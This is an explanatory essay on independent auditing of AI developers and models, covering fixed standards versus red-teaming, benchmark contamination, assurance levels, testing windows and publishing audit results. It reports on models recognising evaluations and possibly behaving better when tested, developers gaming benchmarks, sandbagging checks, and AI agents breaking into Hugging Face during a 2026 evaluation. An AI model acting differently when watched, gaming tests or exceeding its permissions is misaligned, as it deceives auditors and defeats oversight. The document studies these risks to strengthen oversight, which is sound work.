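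A general question about bias leaves open which groups to compare and what conduct to look for, so a company can pick whichever measure makes its system look best. One proposed remedy is to take the question from a specific law, such as the Fair Housing Act, which identifies both. Mökander and colleagues point out that some definitions of fairness are incompatible, so passing one test can mean failing another.

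Opening audits to many outsiders would help prevent narrow questions from giving an incomplete view of a platform, since a tenants' group and a civil rights lawyer, for example, would ask different precise questions about it.

Clear standards also make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor. Raji and colleagues' best evidence is a 2009 study by Carcello and others of Belgian auditors' going-concern opinions, which assess whether a company is likely to stay in business. After Belgium moved towards more rule-based procedures, auditors made fewer errors and became more independent. Rules may have helped because an auditor could tell an unhappy client that the rules required the opinion.

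The Belgian result probably applies better to audits of hiring tools than to audits of weapons risks. Researchers can work out which auditors were wrong about a company by checking whether it survived, and people can count a hiring tool's decisions. But if an auditor wrongly concludes that a model cannot help with a biological attack, nobody may find out until someone attempts one.

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that overly detailed standards have a drawback. A 2019 study by Gao and Zhang suggests that when rules leave auditors little discretion, they have less reason to develop their skills and may handle unusual cases badly. Auditors can then meet every requirement without understanding the company. This problem matters more for language models than for most company accounts, because the unusual cases are often the dangerous ones.

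### The case for searching

The usual fixed test for a language model is a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Anderljung and colleagues consider many benchmarks highly informative, and anyone can use the same one to compare several models. But benchmarks for some risks, including biological weapons, were still in development in 2023, and others quickly became obsolete as models improved. Once every new model answers nearly all the questions, the score no longer shows how far a model's abilities extend.

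Companies can also game fixed tests. Anderljung and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions standards only while regulators were testing them. The standard was precise and the measurements accurate, but they didn't show how the cars behaved on the road. Surprise backchecks like those that exposed false reports in Gujarat would not have caught this if the second inspector had repeated the same test, because the car would have passed again. Inspectors had to test the cars differently.

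A developer could similarly train its model to refuse the questions on a well-known safety benchmark without making it refuse the same requests when they are reworded. This can also happen unintentionally, for instance when test questions end up in the training data. Mökander and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors run their tests in an environment the developer cannot observe, and that developers promise not to keep the test questions or train on them without permission. Auditors can also plant distinctive material, called canary data, in a test set. If a later model reproduces this material, the developer has probably trained on the test.

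Keeping tests secret doesn't help with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want scrutineers to search for these dangers, by trying to "break" a model (provoke undesirable behaviour) and to "stretch" it (find the upper limit of its abilities). This is why they compare scrutineers to scientists and want safe harbours for them.

On this view, standards should fix the objectives and leave the methods open. For example, a standard might require auditors to determine whether a biology student could use the model to make a dangerous pathogen, rather than to ask 500 questions about pathogens and report how many the model refuses. An auditor could then hold long conversations with the model, connect it to other software or train it further. However, two auditors may use such different methods that nobody can compare their results.

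The competing teams that Anderljung and colleagues recommend would have an advantage that the paper does not mention. An overseer could use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate how many flaws both have missed, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake:

estimated total = (flaws team A found × flaws team B found) / flaws both found

Suppose team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, with six in common. Team B found half of team A's flaws, so it presumably finds about half of all flaws, which would make the total 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find, and neither will be quite true. If the teams rely on the same tricks, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Still, if two good teams find almost entirely different flaws,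 the overseer should suspect that many more remain.

### Whether the two proposals conflict

The proposals agree on more than their language suggests. A question about the Fair Housing Act sets an objective but lets the auditor choose how to answer it, which is how Anderljung and colleagues want standards to work. Both papers also call for rules on auditors' conflicts of interest.

They disagree over methods, as their different readings of Enron suggested, probably mostly because they are trying to prevent different failures. In hiring and housing, people already know what discrimination looks like, but a company might set an easy question or hire a lenient auditor. Fixed procedures limit both risks. With a frontier model, even an honest auditor may not know what to look for.

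Frontier developers can still hire lenient auditors, and an open-ended search makes leniency easier to hide. An auditor who would rather find nothing can search half-heartedly and call the result professional judgment. An overseer cannot check the thoroughness of a search as easily as a pollution reading. Open-ended audits therefore need the safeguards in *Outsider Oversight*, such as independent selection of auditors, even more than fixed tests do.

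Brundage and colleagues try to combine the approaches. They want a standard process for planning, gathering evidence and reporting, within which auditors choose their own methods and can widen the scope when they notice something. They also recommend pre-registration, in which auditors write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. If auditors had to say in advance how large an improvement in novices' success would be serious, they could not raise the threshold after seeing the results. Loosely structured red-teaming would continue alongside these tests to look for new kinds of failure.

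Open-ended search can also lead to new standards. According to Raji and colleagues, *Gender Shades* directly informed an industry standard for facial analysis technology, developed under the engineering body IEEE. After outsiders discover a flaw, a rule can make every developer test for it. This suggests using fixed tests for known dangers and paying people to search for others, although the tests will need regular replacement.

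### Auditing the developer, the model and its applications

Mökander and colleagues had already proposed in February 2023 that audits combine compliance checks, which compare practice with rules, with risk audits, which assess whether a company manages risk adequately. They divided this work among the three layers of their scheme.

| Layer | What the auditor examines | What it can catch | What it may miss |
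|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | The developer's procedures, development records and division of responsibility | Weak controls on who may use the model; careless handling of personal data; flaws for which nobody is responsible | How the model behaves in a particular product |
| Model | Performance, robustness, information security, truthfulness and training data, before release | Memorised personal data; failures on unusual prompts; common falsehoods | Harms that depend on local law or on who uses the product |
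| Application | Whether a product's purpose is lawful and suits the model, and how the product affects people over time | Discrimination; exaggerated claims about the product; harm that appears after release | Flaws that this product happens not to reveal |

For a hypothetical hospital chatbot that answers questions about medicines, the governance audit would check whether the developer recorded the model's intended uses and told the hospital about its limitations. The model audit might include TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 fields that measures how often a model repeats falsehoods. Mökander and colleagues warn that a strong score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field, so the hospital would learn little from it about the chatbot's accuracy on doses. The application audit would test the chatbot itself and might find that it misunderstands patients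 who write in broken English.

Each audit gives the others something to check. The hospital's auditor can see whether the chatbot allows for the limitations the model audit found. The developer can use records of the chatbot's mistakes to improve the model, and the next governance audit can check whether the developer has a procedure for doing so. The three audits need different skills, so different organisations may do them.

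This scheme handles ordinary harms better than extreme ones. The four example properties that Mökander and colleagues give for model audits do not include dangerous capabilities. They discuss malicious use mainly as a risk that governance audits can reduce by reviewing licences and access controls. The scheme also barely covers harm from AI agents that work inside the developer before any product exists, like those that broke into Hugging Face in 2026. A governance audit might catch weak procedures for such agents, but the application layer concerns firms that build products on the model.

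Separate checks can also miss problems in how the parts fit together. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole company from one part of it. An audit may correctly find that the main public model is well controlled, even though an internal version with broader permissions is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software lets it take a long series of actions. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights open to theft. In each case, an accurate finding about one part would mislead a reader who applied it to the whole company.

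### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's engineers had to design their cars to behave differently in tests. Language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, apparently without anyone deliberately teaching them to. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. Two of the co-authors work at Britain's AI Security Institute. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and agent sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a record, such as whether it seemed to serve a practical task or to measure performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

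The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. A score of 0.89 doesn't mean that the model recognised 89% of tests. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

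Other studies support this. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that awareness increases with size across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. Researchers can also find signs of awareness without asking a model anything. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that used the models' internal activity could tell test prompts from real ones in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7.

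None of these figures shows that a model acts differently because it has recognised a test. Li and colleagues measured only what models could tell when asked. As *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) explains, the question itself may prompt the awareness, and the model may answer dishonestly. The public records that Li and colleagues used may also differ from any one company's real traffic.

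The evidence about behaviour is more troubling but less complete. Li and colleagues report that in Apollo Research's tests for scheming, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs. They also report that Anthropic saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention such suspicions more often as training progressed, rising from 20% to 80%. In several experiments, models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals associated with awareness. This suggests that awareness can affect behaviour, but it doesn't show how often awareness spoils an ordinary safety test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

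In the worst case, a model behaves well in every test it recognises. The auditor then sees

observed rate of bad behaviour = (1 − share of tests recognised) × real rate.

If a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those, the auditor will observe misbehaviour in 0.5% of tests. In 200 tests the auditor should expect one incident instead of ten, with about a 37% chance of seeing none. Running more tests of the same kind helps only if the model fails to recognise some of them. Tests can also overestimate misbehaviour, since a model may behave badly in a simulation because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake.

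Open-ended search doesn't solve this problem. A red-teamer's strange requests may be even easier to recognise as tests than a benchmark is, and every situation an auditor constructs is somewhat artificial.

Auditors have a few partial remedies:

- They can replay real conversations and have the new model write the latest reply, a technique that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025. Li and colleagues found that the original model's influence on the results persisted even after they replaced the last nine messages, so these replays are imperfect substitutes for real use.
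- They can look for awareness in a model's internal activity, or suppress it and repeat the test. This requires access that outsiders rarely get to the leading commercial models.
- They can measure how recognisable their tests are and publish the figure beside the results, as Li and colleagues recommend.

The last remedy is the easiest, and it changes what an auditor can honestly conclude. Instead of "The model does not deceive its users," the auditor would write "We saw no deception in tests that the model could usually identify as tests." The second statement may be less useful to a developer for advertising, but readers can see from it which part of the evidence is missing.

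### How much confidence a conclusion deserves

Brundage and colleagues propose that every frontier audit state an AI Assurance Level (AAL). Reviewers in other fields already distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance, the second implying more confidence. The four levels differ in how much the auditor relies on the company's word, how much of the company the audit covers, and whether it could uncover deliberate deception.

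| Level | Typical duration | Basis for the conclusion | What the audit could still miss | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, and largely the company's own statements | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Mainly evidence the auditor gathers, including repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
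| AAL-3, high | Several years | Authority to examine anything, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these estimates are very uncertain. The top levels could cost several million dollars a year. AAL-1 is the proposed minimum for frontier AI, and AAL-2 is proposed soon for the leading developers. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat.

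Only AAL-1 was clearly feasible by late 2026. METR's review of four developers and Apollo's assessment at OpenAI had put parts of AAL-2 into practice, but Apollo can examine only the claims it has agreed with the company. AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and California has until 2028 to write its criteria for designating them. AAL-3 remains some way off. It would give auditors authority to look at any system or decision and require somebody other than the developer to pay them. The forecasts for the top two levels also assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

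The levels measure confidence that the auditor has seen what matters and that the company is not hiding it, but they don't supply the missing definition of serious help with weapons. An AAL-3 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer ran every test in its safety policy, even if the policy set the threshold too high. The company might also be honest about a model that behaves differently in tests. Brundage and colleagues include checks for sandbagging, with some access to the model's internals, but only from AAL-2 upwards. An AAL-1 report that found no dangerous behaviour is therefore weak evidence about any model that can tell when someone is testing it.

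## How much scrutiny a model gets, when, and for how long

An audit at the lowest assurance level takes weeks and one at the third level takes years, so someone has to decide which models get the longer audits. Anderljung and colleagues propose proportionality, the "P" in ASPIRE, which means that outsiders should give riskier models more scrutiny. They also want outsiders to have at least six months with a frontier model before its developer releases it. Proportionality is easy to defend, but the six-month minimum is harder to justify because GPT-4, the only AI model they cite as a precedent, did not get six months of outside testing.

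### Scaling scrutiny to risk

Nobody can measure a new model's risk directly, so Anderljung and colleagues suggest proxies for it:

- Capability: a more capable model is more likely to have dangerous abilities. People will also trust it with more important decisions, so its innocent mistakes cost more.
- Novelty: experts understand a model less well if its developer used a new training method, or far more data and computing power than before.
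- Area of use: mistakes matter more in medicine, aviation or law enforcement.
- Reach: a model that affects many people deserves more attention than one that affects few.

The first proxy is circular, since scrutineers can learn what a model can do only by examining it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want regulators to start from a prediction based on earlier models, then raise or lower scrutiny as results come in. Suppose three successive models answered 30, 40 and 50 of 100 hard virology questions. A regulator might expect the next one to answer about 60 and plan four weeks of testing. If that model answers 80 in the first tests, the regulator should plan a longer period.

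Adding scrutiny late is harder than removing it. By the time a surprising result arrives, the developer may have announced a launch date and the auditors may have other work. A regulator with little power to delay a launch would do better to start with a pessimistic prediction and reduce scrutiny if the results are better than predicted.

Anderljung and colleagues draw on aviation, where changes to an existing aircraft design face less scrutiny than an entirely new design, so inspectors can concentrate on what has changed. They also draw on biosafety levels, the four sets of precautions for laboratories that handle microbes, which run from level 1 for harmless strains to level 4 for agents such as the Ebola virus. Because the levels are fixed, everybody knows in advance which duties come with each one, and nobody has to negotiate them under pressure. Anthropic had already borrowed the idea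 of fixed levels for its own safety policy in 2023.

Both approaches work less well for AI. A laboratory usually knows which microbe it is handling, but a regulator has to work out which class a language model belongs in, without agreed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Aircraft engineers can list the parts they have changed and trace what those parts affect, but a little extra training, or new software around a language model, can change its behaviour in ways its developer did not intend.

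Brundage and colleagues compare models with each other instead of setting fixed thresholds. They call a system frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, and frontier systems should get at least an AAL-1 audit. AAL-2 audits would go to developers that, for example, had in the past year produced a system within three months of the best at the time. This approach is simple to apply and directs attention to the newest systems, which people understand least. But a model can drop out of the frontier group because its rivals improve, even if it can still help someone make a weapon.

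### Three stages, three sets of decisions

Anderljung and colleagues want outsiders involved throughout a model's life, because each stage involves decisions that their findings could change.

| Stage | What outsiders can do | Decisions they should inform |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Study smaller, similar models; inspect training data; test the model at intervals during training | Whether to begin or continue training; how strongly to guard the model against theft |
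| Before release | Imitate malicious users; stress-test the safeguards; identify limits that customers need to know about | Whether to release the model, and in what form |
| After release | Look for new abilities and failures; study the model's effects on society | Whether to strengthen safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model |

At the development stage, outsiders can also check whether a developer is following its responsible scaling policy, a public commitment to stop scaling up or deploying models that have outgrown its protective measures. A flaw found then may be cheaper to fix. Thieves might also steal a finished model before its release, so a developer that waits for pre-release tests may learn too late that it needed better security. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face added another reason to check early, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during an evaluation, with no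 customer involved.

Scrutiny before release can influence how a model is launched as well as when. OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers to test GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations, in four phases between early March and late June 2024 (*GPT-4o System Card*, 2024). The first three phases used an internal tool and the last used the full iPhone app. OpenAI released the text and image functions in May but held back the new voice mode, so outsiders could still influence the riskier part of the launch after the model was on sale.

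Users often discover abilities that nobody noticed before release, for instance by finding better prompts or connecting the model to other software. A model that looked harmless at launch may therefore prove dangerous years later. The developer can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers but cannot recall published weights, so pre-release scrutiny matters more for open models than the general scheme suggests.

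### Where the six months came from

Anderljung and colleagues write that GPT-4 "received six months of pre-deployment evaluations", citing its system card. But in the card, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described a broader effort, writing that it had spent "six months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". On its product page, the company likewise described the six months as its own work to make the model safer. Much of that time evidently went to retraining the model and building safeguards.

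OpenAI worried that launching GPT-4 would speed up a race between developers, and cited this in the GPT-4 system card as one reason for taking six months before the launch. Forecasters it consulted predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race further. OpenAI did not present six months as the time that adequate testing requires.

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields from chemistry to law. The Financial Times (2023), which interviewed more than a dozen of them, reported that each spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months. Lauren Kahn, who studies how AI affects the risk of accidental war, spent about 10 hours, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). But another tester,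 Nathan Labenz, set aside his other projects and worked on GPT-4 full-time for two months, as he recounts in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*.

If 50 experts each worked 10 to 40 hours, they spent 500 to 2,000 hours in total, or about 12 to 50 weeks for one person working 40 hours a week. Labenz adds perhaps 350 hours. This suggests that the outsiders' combined effort was on the order of one person's working year, but the estimate is rough because it applies the newspaper's range to everyone and some teams may have done more.

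The Alignment Research Center, which did not have the final version of the model, called its own testing "insufficient for many reasons", as the Federation of American Scientists reported. OpenAI agreed that the centre would have to do more testing before anyone could reliably judge the released model. OpenAI's own staff adversarially tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release.

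GPT-4 is still some evidence for allowing plenty of calendar time, because OpenAI used the experts' findings to retrain the model and then had people test it again. Repeating that cycle takes months even if each tester contributes only a few days. But GPT-4 is not a precedent for six months of external scrutiny. Anderljung and colleagues also compare AI with new medicines and aircraft, which can undergo several years of testing. Those comparisons show that long testing periods are possible, but they don't establish that six months is the right length for a language model.

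### The warning from the Boeing 737 MAX

The main argument against haste comes from the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Anderljung and colleagues attribute the crashes partly to a certification process that Boeing rushed to meet competitive delivery schedules.

The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX was rushed even though it took five years, from Boeing's application in 2012 to approval by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2017. The FAA had delegated so much authority that Boeing itself certified 96% of the aircraft's parts, according to Brundage and colleagues. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, but in internal surveys 39% of them reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Managers often overruled technical experts to protect the schedule.

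The 737 MAX also shows how proportional scrutiny can fail. Boeing sought approval for it as a modified version of a much older aircraft, which under the aviation rule means less scrutiny than a new design would get. But the modifications included new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading in both crashes. An AI developer could similarly present a model as a minor update when further training has given it new abilities, and if the developer decides what counts as minor, it also decides how much scrutiny the model gets.

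Congress responded in 2020 by limiting self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthening protection for whistleblowers. The equivalent for AI audits would be to let someone other than the developer classify changes, and to protect auditors and staff who ask for a delay. A six-month minimum would reduce the pressure on them, but a company determined to launch on schedule could still overrule them before the six months were up.

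### Six months and the pace of releases

Since GPT-4, leading models have replaced each other quickly. In a 2026 data insight on GPT-4's lead, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the median time a model spends at the top of Epoch's capabilities index at about seven weeks. Several newer models might therefore overtake a model during a six-month external test.

This does not make the demand impossible. If every developer had to wait, each model would arrive later, but releases could continue at the same rate. The strain would fall on the auditors, because they would have to test several models at once:

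models under test = new models per week × weeks of testing per model.

If a new model topped the index every seven weeks and each test took 26 weeks, about 3.7 models would be under test at any time, compared with 0.6 if each test took four weeks. The real figure would be higher, because many frontier models never top the index but would still need testing. Longer tests would stretch the few people qualified to run them, and someone would have to pay for the extra work.

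If only some developers waited, their competitors could overtake them, so each has a reason to refuse unless the rule binds everyone. A long wait also doesn't address risks inside the company, because the developer could use the model there for the whole six months.

In practice, outsiders have had far less time. Brundage and colleagues reported in January 2026 that evaluators rarely got access more than a few weeks before a launch, and that testing windows were often only days long. By contrast, they wrote, certification takes months in aviation and nuclear safety, and even for lower-risk consumer products. OpenAI's later arrangements with Apollo Research and Transluce last four months and six weeks respectively, but they examine particular questions about its models and tests and don't set a fixed waiting period before each release.

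Auditors may get less testing time than even a short window suggests. Brundage and colleagues describe faults in the developer's interface that emerge only after hours of testing, very low limits on auditors' queries, and model updates that invalidate earlier results. Some providers substitute a weaker model without warning when their systems are overloaded.

The limits on queries matter more as models take on longer tasks. Suppose an auditor wants a model to attempt each of 200 tasks five times, and each attempt lasts eight hours. The tests take

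1,000 attempts × 8 hours ÷ number of attempts running at once.

If the developer allows ten at once, the tests need 800 hours, or about 33 days without a break. If it allows 100, they need 80 hours, which is under four days. Developers could therefore shorten some testing by giving auditors more computing power. But a study that follows novices through eight weeks of laboratory work still takes at least eight weeks, and the auditors still have to read and understand the results.

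For these reasons, a rule that guaranteed outsiders enough computing power, staff time and rounds of retesting would be more useful than six months alone. Anderljung and colleagues ask for money and computing resources as well as time, but they specify an amount only for time.

### Auditing whenever something changes

Results from a fixed testing period before release also become less informative as the developer changes the product. Brundage and colleagues report that developers often make such changes without giving outsiders early access to reassess the risk.

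Brundage and colleagues would instead match the frequency of checks to the speed of change:

- Auditors would examine a company's governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year.
- Major training runs, releases, further training and serious incidents would trigger a review.
- Automated monitoring would run all the time, to detect changes in the model's behaviour, its settings and how people use it.

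Each certificate would name the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it, and a significant change to any of these would trigger a review or a downgrade. Similarly, companies with information security certificates have to maintain their controls and correct weaknesses, and aviation organisations have to seek an amended approval when a change means they no longer meet the requirements.

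It is again hard to decide which changes are significant, since the effects of an update can be subtle. Reviewing every update would overwhelm auditors, but a developer that chooses which updates to report can leave out the ones it would rather not have reviewed. Outsiders can detect some changes themselves. A project called stampr-AI, for example, tests models through their public interfaces for signs that the provider has changed them.

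Automated monitoring mostly detects departures from known behaviour, so it cannot replace the search for unknown dangers before release. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies and who thinks auditors must find ways to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling random interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems. Ordinary use is better evidence of how a model behaves now, but deliberate tests can explore situations that no user has yet created.

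Permanent access would avoid the rush before each launch, because auditors would already know the company and its models. Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 partly so that outsiders could check whether developers were slowing down, which a visit before each release could not show. But auditors who stay for months may become too friendly with the staff. Chiodo worries about auditors who have a desk and go to Friday drinks, and the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither offers evidence from AI companies, but the worry gets some support from the supplier inspectors who became more lenient at sites they already knew.

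### Rules that have taken effect or soon will

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the binding AI Act, comes closest to requiring outside tests of models. Brundage and colleagues write that signatories must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model goes on sale, at least to the extent that they can find qualified assessors. That exception may matter a lot while assessors are scarce. Most leading developers had signed by early 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

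The code gives at least 20 working days as an example of adequate time for most evaluations. That is about four weeks, longer than many of the windows that Brundage and colleagues describe but less than a sixth of the six-month minimum that Anderljung and colleagues wanted. Like the aviation rule, the code allows lighter scrutiny of familiar designs, with criteria for treating a new model as "similarly safe" to one already assessed.

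Illinois has gone further than other American states. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to commission an independent audit every year from 2028, while California's two laws on auditors do not require anyone to have an audit. Illinois developers must also publish a safety framework, update it annually and issue a report before they deploy a new or modified frontier model, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that offered advice on the bill's wording.

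An annual audit suits the things that change slowly, which Brundage and colleagues would check once or twice a year, such as whether a company follows its own safety framework. But it is a poor way to catch a dangerous model before launch. According to the coalition, the developer writes the report before each release, and the independent audit may not happen until months later. If the median that Epoch AI measured still holds in 2028, about seven new models will take the lead between annual audits.

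## Publishing audit results and acting on them

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and each will end in a report. Somebody then has to decide what the developer must do about any faults and who may read the report, since a company can easily ignore a finding that nobody else hears about.

### From a finding to a remedy

Suppose an auditor finds that a tenant-screening tool wrongly rejects people with foreign names more often than other applicants. Under Raji and colleagues' proposal, the auditor registers a report in a database of audit results. The public, or at least people who pass a vetting process, can read a summary. The regulator may see more, including what the vendor considers trade secrets, and can impose a penalty. A later audit checks whether the vendor repaired the tool. Repeat audits matter because companies don't always keep their promises. According to Raji and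 colleagues, recurring audits found that Facebook's job and housing adverts still discriminated against minority users after the company had said this would stop.

The registry is meant to stop vendors from hiding or editing results. Without one, a vendor could hire several auditors and publish only the most flattering report. If each auditor independently has a 30% chance of missing a fault, a vendor that hires four has a 76% chance of getting at least one clean report, since 1 − 0.7⁴ is about 0.76. A registry would show all four reports.

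The proposed registry covers only finished reports, so a vendor that expects a bad result could cancel the audit before the auditor writes one. Registering each audit when it begins, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, would make cancelled audits visible.

Raji and colleagues give less detail about remedies. In several of the schemes they surveyed, the auditor can only recommend changes. Anderljung and colleagues want outsiders' findings to inform a developer's decisions, but a developer can take a finding into account and still go ahead. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, so somebody with authority over the developer would at least know about the problem. The public would get a summary or a redacted version, and the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

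### Rules on who sees what

Raji and colleagues call their approach restricted transparency and support it with examples from American finance and medicine. The table compares the main ones.

| System | What the public sees | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| EDGAR, the database of company filings | Who audited which company, the audit report and the name of the partner in charge | The auditor's working papers |
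| PCAOB inspections of accounting firms | Faults in individual audits, and quality-control weaknesses that the firm fails to fix | Quality-control weaknesses that the firm fixes within 12 months |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval of medical devices | A summary of safety and effectiveness, with limited data, once the agency has decided | Everything before the decision, and confidential material afterwards |

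EDGAR is useful partly because financial audit reports follow a standard form, so an unusual conclusion stands out. AI audits vary much more, and their reports would be hard to search or compare in a database unless auditors agreed on a format. Brundage and colleagues propose a format that covers scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations.

The FDA's summaries are a useful model for audits before a launch, since a developer would not have to reveal its plans early. But the agency reads the whole application and decides whether the medical device may go on sale, so its summary explains an official decision. A summary of an AI audit would have less authority if no official had read the full audit.

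The 12 months that the PCAOB allows for repairs would be too long for AI, because a developer might withdraw a faulty model before anyone learned of the fault. Customers of a model already on sale may also need a warning sooner, whereas an accounting firm's weak procedures seldom put anyone in immediate danger. The 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a repair would fit better. The PCAOB itself judges whether a firm has fixed the problem, and an AI developer likewise should not be able to keep a finding secret by certifying its own repair.

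### Whether publication changes conduct

The evidence that Raji and colleagues collected on publication is mixed. One study found that food businesses complied better with safety rules when the law required their inspection results to be published. Investors also react to bad news. Shares in SuperGen, a drug maker, plummeted after the FDA revealed that the company had overstated the safety and efficacy of its cancer drug. This is only one case, and the news came from a regulator, not an auditor.

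Publication may also improve the auditors. One study found that auditors the public recognised for accuracy produced more accurate audits, particularly when they had conflicts of interest, though careful auditors may simply have been more likely to earn recognition. In some American states, certain financial auditors must let shareholders see their communications and records, and this improved the auditors' conduct. Secrecy seems to have the opposite effect. An analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers' labour audits found that confidentiality kept other researchers and campaign groups from checking them.

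Other studies found that publishing food inspection results did not work. An analysis of restaurant grades in ten jurisdictions found that inspectors gave inconsistent and inflated grades. Grading also required inspectors to settle whether grades were accurate, which took time away from more serious hazards.

Restaurant grades show the risks of giving AI models a simple public score. If nearly every restaurant gets an A, diners learn little from the letter, but a restaurant that gets a B has a strong reason to dispute it. AI developers would have at least as much reason to dispute a low score, and far fewer people are qualified to settle the argument.

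A published result also has to reach someone who can act on it. A bank can switch to another language model, but people whom the police monitor with a faulty tool have no such choice. Publication helps them mainly if a journalist, court or legislator takes up the finding. Publishing more does not necessarily help. Raji and colleagues cite research on European privacy pop-ups, which tired users out without meaningfully improving their privacy.

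Publication also costs money. Raji and colleagues cite an average of $2.2 million per listed company for complying with the financial reporting requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Most of that presumably pays for keeping and checking records, so it is a poor guide to the cost of publishing a summary. A new company selling one hiring tool might struggle to pay that much, but a frontier developer would not.

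### Secrecy, prior review and borrowed methods

Companies can weaken the effect of even a well-done audit. HireVue made readers of its audit sign a non-disclosure agreement, and a contract restricted how widely Pymetrics' auditors could share their results. A company's right to review the report before publication is less conspicuous but may matter more, because an auditor who expects objections may leave out the awkward parts.

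A company can also use an outsider's reputation without the outsider's consent, as Clearview AI did when it claimed perfect accuracy for every demographic group under the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) method. In 2018 the ACLU had tested Amazon's face recognition software by comparing photographs of members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. The ACLU designed the test to expose a danger, but Clearview treated a good result on a similar test as certification, and the ACLU publicly objected.

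Even a perfect score on such a test is compatible with a fair number of errors. If a product makes no mistakes on *n* faces, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n.

Suppose a company tests its facial recognition system on 800 faces and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 0.37%, or about 370 mistakes in 100,000 searches. If only 40 of the faces belonged to darker-skinned women, the error rate for that group could be as high as 7%. A claim about all demographic groups therefore needs a large sample from each.

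A registry would help in cases like this, because anyone could check that the ACLU had not audited Clearview.

### What evaluators may publish

METR has disclosed more than most evaluators about the terms under which it publishes. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR wrote that it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review.

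It nevertheless warned readers that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and told them not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Sato, one of METR's authors, gave a similar account of its earlier GPT-5 report. The redactions in that report covered details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report.

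There is no reason to doubt this account, but it covers only published reports. If a company blocked a report entirely, the public might never learn that it existed.

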